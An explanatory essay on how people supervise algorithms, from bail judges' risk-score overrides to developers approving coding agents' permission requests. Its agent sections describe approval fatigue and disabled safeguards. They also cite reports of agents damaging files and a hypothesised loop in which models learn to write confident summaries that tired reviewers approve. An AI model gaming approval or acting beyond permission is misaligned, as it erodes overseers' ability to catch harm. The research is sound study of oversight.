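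Lin, Kim and Tong (2022) analysed how people managing their own type 1 diabetes use an insulin-dosing algorithm in *What Drives Algorithm Use?*. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin uses 221,000 insulin dosing decisions to test an explanation from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm after it errs than in themselves after their own errors. If this holds for insulin, a patient's use of the algorithm should fall more after the algorithm makes a mistake than it rises after the patient makes one.

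The records showed the opposite. Patients cut their use of the algorithm less after its mistakes than they raised it after their own.

To find out why, the researchers ran a controlled laboratory experiment with both one-shot and repeated decisions. The asymmetry favoured humans in one-shot decisions, as it had in 2015, but favoured the algorithm in repeated decisions, as it had among the patients. The 2015 result therefore seems to depend on asking people for a single choice after they have watched the algorithm err. Since both patterns appeared in the laboratory, the reversal can't be due only to something specific to diabetes, such as fear of a bad dose. Gill and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players, who also made repeated choices, showed an asymmetry in the same direction, though it was small enough to be due to chance.

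Lin concludes that feedback on performance is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms when people interact with them repeatedly. That seems right for the average response to a mistake, but it doesn't mean that use will keep rising. Suppose each mistake by the algorithm makes a patient 2 percentage points less likely to use it next time, and each of the patient's own mistakes makes them 3 points more likely to. If both err equally often and nothing else matters, use settles at 60%, because a patient who uses the algorithm for most doses sees mostly the algorithm's mistakes. If the patient errs twice as often as the algorithm, use settles at 75%. A patient can therefore react less strongly to the algorithm's mistakes than to their own and still reject it a quarter of the time, even though it errs half as often.

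Some of the algorithm's apparent mistakes in the patients' records may have other causes, because blood sugar can be too high or too low when a patient exercises or misjudges the size of a meal. Patients who know this may sensibly keep relying on the algorithm after a bad reading. The records also show how patients changed their use of the algorithm, not whether they overrode the right doses.

### Bail judges and risk scores

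In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court or be arrested again. The judge sees the score, sometimes with a recommendation, and makes the decision.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest.

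Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Slightly more than half of all overrides were still decisions to detain, because recommendations to release were much more common. Judges did pay attention to the algorithm, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

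Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants released in line with it. This alone does not show that the judges were wrong, because a judge who thinks the algorithm detains too many people will release more of them and accept some additional misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

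The comparison is difficult because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would have released 70 of the same people and 10 others. Of the judge's 80, 12 commit misconduct, 9 of them among the 70 people on both lists and 3 among the 10 whom only the judge would release. The algorithm's choices would have led to the same 9 cases, plus anywhere from 0 to 10 more among the people whom only the algorithm would release. Its total would be between 9 and 19, compared with the judge's 12, so the judge may have done slightly worse than the algorithm or much better.

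Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by comparing judges. Which judge gets a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, but some release far more of them than others. If one judge releases almost everyone with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those people is close to what it would be if the court released the whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released.

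By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Over the whole period, roughly 750 more defendants missed court or were rearrested as a result. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These results depend on the estimates for people whom judges detained. Without the comparison across judges, and allowing for every possible outcome among the detained, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct, which makes the finding much more credible than that range suggests. But a court's raw records alone aren't enough to tell whether its judges are improving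 on the algorithm.

Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who lost to it overrode it about equally often, at similar scores and for similar defendants, so the override rate doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones here either. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in the misconduct rate.

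A violent crime by someone on release is highly visible, and it is about the only dramatic feedback a bail judge gets. A harmless person who spends weeks in jail looks like any other detained defendant. This imbalance pushes judges towards detention whether or not detention is right.

The city's judges may also have had unusually little to add. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might make better overrides. The law let the city's judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions on misconduct alone. The same comparison would be misleading at sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals.

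Angelova and colleagues conclude that the best supervisors can add to an algorithm's accuracy, although most would do better to follow it. A court would find it hard to give discretion only to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them.

### Recommendations as cover

The pressure to avoid blame can also push judges towards a recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in what Kentucky judges saw when deciding bail. Before June 2011, they saw an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk but no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk score was below a cutoff. The method of calculating the score stayed the same, so the effect of the recommendation could be separated from the effect of the information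 in the score.

Albright estimates that the algorithm's recommendations increased decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had the scores behind the recommendations, so the recommendations should have made no difference if judges used the algorithm only for its information. For cases near the cutoff, the March 2024 draft also gives an increase of about 50%, while another version of the abstract gives 30–40%.

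These figures also suggest that judges overrode the recommendation most of the time. An increase of 10 to 15 points that amounts to half of the earlier rate implies a rise from around 20–30% to 30–45%. If nothing else had changed, judges would still have required money bail in more than half of the cases where the state advised against it. The recommendation nevertheless had a large effect, so a high override rate doesn't show that a recommendation is useless.

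Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame judges face if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that introduced it, but one who went against it is more exposed than before. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, since a recommendation is also easier to act on than a score and shows judges what the legislature wants.

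Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky reform in 2018, had also found that judges in different places responded differently, and that this could widen racial gaps. Giving judges the same recommendation for similar defendants therefore doesn't guarantee that those defendants will be treated alike if judges can override it.

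Concern for reputation can also lead people to override an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to look skilled. Skilled workers have information of their own, which gives them more reason to disagree with the algorithm. A less skilled worker can imitate them by overriding the algorithm, even when it is more likely to be right. In the model, this makes the final forecasts less accurate, especially when the algorithm is more uncertain. The paper suggests that this could explain some of the poor overrides by the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied.

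Which effect is stronger probably depends on what other people notice. A bail judge whose released defendant commits a violent crime may face public anger, so the recommendation is valuable as a defence. A forecaster who never departs from the software may be asked what they are paid for. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, adds that officials can also lose legitimacy by relying on a score that people think misrepresents a defendant.

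### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

The bail judges' overrides mostly made decisions worse. A fault in a child-welfare system provides evidence of supervisors who corrected an algorithm.

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that informs this decision. The algorithm combines hundreds of pieces of county data about the people in each report, such as past child-welfare involvement and criminal history, into a single score for the risk to the children. County guidelines strongly encourage workers to order an investigation for the highest scores.

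For some time, the system miscalculated inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare, so workers saw some wrong scores. The researchers could identify the faulty recommendations using the correct inputs, without waiting to see what happened to the children. Field records don't usually make this possible.

According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers sometimes ordered investigations despite a low displayed score, drawing on their experience and other information. They could still look up the correct history in the county's data systems and had enough freedom to act on it.

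This is good evidence that people can catch a system's errors in real work, but the conditions were favourable. The fault affected particular inputs, and workers had access to the correct versions of those inputs as well as the caller's account. They would have been much less likely to notice errors if the county had given them only the score, or if the algorithm had weighed correct data badly. A later check against the correct data can also show only that a score was wrong, not whether an investigation was needed, since one might be unnecessary even where the corrected score is high.

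The screeners and the bail judges both had information beyond the algorithm's score. Some of the screeners' information bore directly on the fault. The less successful judges gave weight to details that were weak predictors of misconduct, such as an out-of-state address. Additional information therefore does not guarantee a good override, because it has to reveal an error in the recommendation.

### Drivers, merchants and hiring managers

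Evidence on whether employees' overrides help businesses is mixed, even though businesses record profits and earnings. Some studies explain why people override without showing whether they gain from it.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied a large ride-hailing platform that began recommending where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time of day, or if other drivers were doing something else.

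Either response may be reasonable. A driver who has often found passengers outside a station at six o'clock has relevant evidence, and so do other drivers. Liu and colleagues also point out that algorithms serving a whole system can create conflicting incentives. For example, a platform may want to spread cars across a city to shorten waiting times, while each driver wants to be where fares are highest. A driver who ignores such a recommendation may earn more while passengers wait longer. Whether that override counts as underreliance depends on whether it is judged by the driver's goal or the platform's.

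Drivers who copy each other can also all make the same mistake. If most of them ignore a good recommendation, a newcomer sees few people following it and has a reason to ignore it too. Similarly, in Ahana Biswas's simulation of AI use, simulated users stopped checking answers because their peers had stopped.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), a paper on designing recommendations for people who will follow only some of them, distinguishes overrides based on better information, which can improve results, from overrides based on a general preference for human judgement. It cites a 2020 field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants overrode a computer system's demand forecasts. Their overrides improved performance in some circumstances and reduced it in others. Such a company would lose out by either banning overrides or allowing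 all of them, so it needs to find out where its merchants have better information than the system.

Evidence on hiring is less favourable to overrides. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode algorithmic recommendations about job applicants made worse hires overall. This suggests that much of the managers' discretion reflected mistakes or personal preferences. But managers with weaker applicants might also override more and hire worse people, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how well it accounts for differences between applicants. As in the courts, an employer never learns how the people it turned down would have performed.

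Studies of medical guidelines, which are recommendations but not automated ones, also provide evidence on professional discretion. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the physicians' departures from the guidelines, and many physicians did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other people do, perhaps because they know more. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since physicians have strong reason to be careful with a spouse or child.

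### Speed of feedback and size of stakes

The settings differ in how soon supervisors can learn from a result, what stays hidden and who suffers from a mistake:

| Setting | When results usually appear | What stays hidden | Who suffers from a mistake | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts | Hours to months | Whether the rejected advice would have helped | The patient | Reviewers approved anywhere from few to nearly all overrides |
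| Insulin doses | Hours | How the other dose would have worked | The supervisor | Own mistakes raised use more than the algorithm's reduced it |
| Bail | Weeks to months | What detained people would have done | Defendants and the public | Overrides increased misconduct |
| Child welfare | Months or longer | Much of what happens without an investigation | The child and family | Workers corrected some wrong scores |
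| Ride-hailing | Minutes | Earnings in the recommended place | The driver, passengers and the platform | Drivers trusted experience and peers |
| Stocking car parts | Weeks to months | Results under the original forecast | The retailer | Overrides helped in some circumstances |
| Hiring | Months | How rejected applicants would have performed | The employer | Managers who overrode more made worse hires |

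Fast feedback may bring people round to a good algorithm, but it should reduce use of the algorithm when the advice isn't good for the person receiving it. Patients learn how their decisions turned out within hours, and they moved towards the algorithm after their own mistakes. Judges wait months to find out, and mostly override the algorithm badly. Ride-hailing drivers learn even faster than patients, but what they learned gave them a reason to reject the advice.

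Patients and judges also differ in too many other ways to conclude that the speed of feedback explains the different results. Patients try both their own doses and the algorithm's, so they see each option fail, but judges can't see whether someone they detained would have been harmless if released. Patients also bear the consequences of their own choices. The two studies measured different things as well. One tracked changes in use after a mistake, and the other compared the accuracy of overrides with that of the algorithm. The same pattern might have appeared in both settings if the studies had measured the same behaviour.

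Lin's laboratory work gives firmer evidence, because it produced the two asymmetries under controlled conditions. It supports the claim that repetition matters but doesn't show that the speed of feedback does, since people can make repeated decisions with slow feedback or a single decision with fast feedback.

In the bail data, judges who outperformed the algorithm had about as many years of experience as judges who did worse than it. If judges learned much from seeing how their releases turned out, the more experienced ones should have done better. They didn't, which fits de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, in which a supervisor who sees only some outcomes can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. It could also mean that judges learn all they can in the first year or two, or that those who stay in the job differ from those who leave.

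The records provide even less evidence about how stakes affect overrides. Physicians override a much larger share of recommendations than the bail judges did, but that may only be because more of the alerts they receive are false. A fair comparison would need cases that differ in what is at stake but have equally accurate recommendations and the same supervisors.

The closest test in these records of whether people override better when more is at stake comes from the bail study. Angelova and colleagues found broadly similar results for defendants facing more and less severe charges, so the judges' overrides were not confined to cases that seemed minor. The test is rough because the severity of a charge is an imperfect guide to how much harm a person would do if released. But the result does not support the hope that supervisors who override badly in minor cases will do much better in serious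 ones.

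## Studies of people approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use the internet to finish a task described in ordinary words. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In their more cautious settings, these agents ask for permission before many steps. A programmer who wants a bug fixed might have to approve running the existing tests, then installing a missing package, and then deleting a folder of old files.

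The programmer supervises the agent and can approve or refuse each request. According to OpenAI, Codex users can also approve a type of action for the rest of the session. The programmer can interrupt the agent while it works, or switch the requests off and keep using the agent without that safeguard.

These requests come much faster than bail cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts them at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Many also concern effects that reading the finished code would not reveal. For example, a command can send a file of passwords to a stranger even if the finished program works correctly.

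### One dangerous command per session

The same article reports the largest experiment on such requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

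About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the high approval rate, since about 83% approved the command even when it came early. They may have formed a habit of approving requests in earlier work with agents, failed to recognise the danger, or seen no reason to protect a test environment.

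The decline from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Suppose half the testers are careful and slow and would refuse it 25% of the time, while the other half are hasty and would refuse it 5% of the time. The average refusal rate would be 15% early in the session, but if only the hasty testers got through 50 requests, it would then fall to 5% without anyone's attention changing. Randomising when the command appears would not fix this, since a tester still has to reach the fiftieth request to see a command placed after it. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would help, but the first one they noticed would put them on guard.

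The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Under the checking rule, a request that can only damage a test environment deserves little attention, and people in the virtual-reality experiment checked more when a mistake meant a long fall. Developers working on their own code might therefore refuse requests more often than the testers did. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

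The 13.6% is harder to interpret without two other figures. The first is how many testers would have refused the command if they had nothing else to do, which would separate inattention from failure to recognise the danger. The second is how many harmless requests they refused. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, the 5% refusal rate late in the session suggests that they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

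Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check by default, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. It also chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, though that doesn't make the count of refusals wrong. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more cautious and acknowledges that the automatic check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment measured how testers typically review requests, and people may be able to do much better.

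### Independent experiments

In two smaller experiments not backed by a company, people refused unsafe requests much more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People in this group refused those seven actions 59.6% of the time and approved the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

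Some of the seven actions were mild. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The refusal rate for the other six actions was 68%. Only seven people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional request with a short description of the next step approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones.

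| Experiment | Supervisors | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The rarity of the dangerous command probably explains part of the gap. After approving 40 harmless requests, people have less reason to keep reading than if they found a dubious one every two or three screens. Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done, while the participants in the smaller experiments had no other job to do. In simulators, people missed failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Yan's assistant described its actions in plain language, which is easier to judge than a line of code. The three experiments differ in all these ways at once, so it isn't possible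 to tell from them which difference mattered most. Anthropic's experiment is the closest to a programmer's normal working conditions in how rare the dangerous command was and how much other work there was to do.

People approved unsafe requests partly because they lacked information, not just because they were inattentive. When another 20 of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers could see the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done so far, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% without this information. For example, a request to send a report to an approved recipient looks harmless unless the supervisor knows that the report contains figures the user wanted to keep private.

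Answering fewer requests did not make Yan's participants noticeably more careful either. In another group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions, so people answered ten requests instead of 18. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18. However, 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

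Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests (93% in an earlier Anthropic post), and Anthropic suggests that many users are approving by reflex. The high approval rate is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because nearly all of the requests may be safe.

Two developers can have the same approval rate but stop different numbers of dangerous requests. Suppose each gets 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and approves 970. One reads every request and refuses all 5 dangerous ones, along with 25 that are harmless but unnecessary. The other refuses 30 at random and has an 86% chance of stopping none of the 5. A 97% approval rate is proof of mistakes only if more than 3% of requests are dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, for example, a developer who approved 970 must have approved at least 70 dangerous ones.

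It may be reasonable for supervisors not to read every request. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a supervisor catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they will answer about 7,350 requests for each dangerous one they stop. At five seconds per request, that takes about ten hours. This is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a folder that the developer could restore in a minute.

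Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users reject 39% of them, though often for reasons unrelated to danger, since a developer may simply prefer another approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Since people have opinions about plans, and one plan can cover dozens of commands, a developer with limited attention may do well to focus on reviewing plans, as long as the commands that follow stay within them.

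Many developers say they approve agents' requests without much thought. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a faster tool.

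About 77% of the same people said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they behave as they say, an average approval rate hides the fact that they sensibly put more effort into checking these requests. However, glass-cockpit pilots described a more careful policy than they had just followed in the simulator, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

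Being careful with code doesn't seem to make developers careful with permissions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. (Approving one type out of seven this way is a low bar, and for some developers it may be the least risky type.)

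Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions without close review may have caused or seen more incidents, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge makes people careless. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action. This is some evidence against the hope that higher stakes will lead to careful supervision, although these developers may do much of their work in isolated copies of the systems, where an agent can do little damage.

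### Loosening the requests or switching them off

Many users have turned off at least some permission requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed the requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

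Some of these rules permit far more than they appear to. A developer who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that starts with "python". But the agent can write a Python program that deletes or uploads files, and the rule will allow that too. Anthropic says that 43% have rules of this kind and another 5% allow any shell command, although it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

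Other companies describe the same behaviour with fewer numbers. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". It also said that frustrated users switch to a mode without restrictions, or approve commands they don't fully understand. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says that people stop inspecting requests as the requests accumulate, and that the problem is worse when they run several agents at once. Like Anthropic, both companies were introducing ways to reduce the number of requests, so the three companies' accounts are weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

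*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request had been too uninformative to judge (some reports fall into both groups). These counts can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval caused no damage. Making agents ask for approval would not be enough in every case, since a request may not show what the action will do. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, approves whatever the script contains.

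Whether switching off permission requests counts as misuse depends on what else protects the developer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. A developer who runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project, with no passwords and no internet access, risks little by letting it act without approval. Anthropic's usage figures don't separate these developers from those who run an agent on a company's live database.

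### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how supervision differs between new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

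Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A less comforting interpretation is that experienced users have largely stopped checking what the agent does and interrupt it for other reasons.

The shift towards automatic approval can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether automatic approval is on, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for some additional reason. Anthropic suggests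 that they may watch more actively or give the agent harder tasks.

The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have preferred to work this way from the start. Following the same users from their first session would show how much of the difference between new and heavy users comes from experience.

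The reasons for interrupting favour a mixed interpretation. People seem to interrupt mainly to keep the work on course. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), which requires paying attention. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

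Developers also supervise agents before and after they run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, agreed a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. To save effort, some assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. Respondents to the two surveys from 2026 reported more active supervision. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Habits may have changed within the year, or people may overstate in questionnaires how closely they watch.

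Reviewing the result is enough when someone can reverse the agent's mistakes. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified these actions, which come from many products besides Claude Code. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions takes about eight irreversible ones. Interrupting the agent helps with those only if the supervisor does so before the command runs, and it may run in a fraction of a second.

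The February data are therefore good evidence that experienced users still steer their agents, but not that they would stop a dangerous command. "A change of method" seems a fair description of how these users supervise the quality of the work. Letting the agent run without approval looks more like a decline in supervision when the concern is rare and irreversible harm, unless something other than the user's attention prevents that harm.

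### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision itself causes the decline, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. But frequent requests wear down attention, fast and lengthy output makes the agent's work hard to follow, and people who delegate a task get less practice at it. The more capable the agent, the less prepared the person will be when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

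Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that older automation did not have. Suppose a tired developer approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the AI company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its next model on them, that model will tend to write shorter and more confident summaries, which tired developers will approve even more readily. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval is not a reliable sign of good work and AI companies optimise for it.

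The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the claim about attention, despite the doubts about comparing different testers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other uses of AI as evidence for the loss of skill, including one in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. That study did not measure whether a programmer can still spot a destructive command. The feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential effect.

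The slogan also obscures the difference between supervising and delegating. Reading and refusing requests may tire a person for an afternoon, but lasting skill loss more likely comes from no longer doing the work. A programmer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might keep the skill, while one who turns off all approval requests and never writes code could lose it without supervising at all.

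Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long task. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Many approvals get slow feedback or none, which strengthens their case. For example, a developer may discover that they approved bad code when a test fails, but may never learn that a command they approved leaked a password.

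On the other hand, the growing number of interruptions is evidence against a steady loss of engagement. But it doesn't measure skill, and the users who interrupt most may also be the most skilled. Researchers could test whether working with agents makes people worse at supervising them by having programmers review the same kinds of faulty code and dangerous requests before and after six months of working with an agent, alongside a comparison group who kept writing their own code.

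## Accident reports and systems that were switched off

Records of approvals can cover thousands of supervisors but rarely show why any one of them approved a bad request. Accident investigators interview the crew, trace the wiring and ask the company what training it bought to explain a single event. Their findings show that a sequence of errors is possible, but not how common it is.

An investigation also can't establish what would have happened otherwise. When investigators write that an alarm would have alerted someone, they are guessing how that person would have responded.

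### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. The following evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

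About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. These estimates did not allow for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" continuously on a small screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

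The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark. The designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank or unchanging positions. The map on the console therefore kept showing the ship on its track.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But the receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

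The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. The chart room also had an independent receiver for Loran-C, a system of land-based radio stations, and this receiver gave the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

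On the last evening there were several other signs that something was wrong:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | Radar shows an object where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes should be. It is probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one | The chief officer takes it for the entrance buoy without confirming it by eye |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
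| By 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| About 22:20 | The ship veers suddenly | The second officer starts steering by hand |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

The second officer had not seen the buoy but reported that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to show the buoy. The master had asked about the buoys repeatedly and visited the bridge twice during that watch. His questions were one of the few checks that did not depend on the GPS, and the false answer made that check ineffective.

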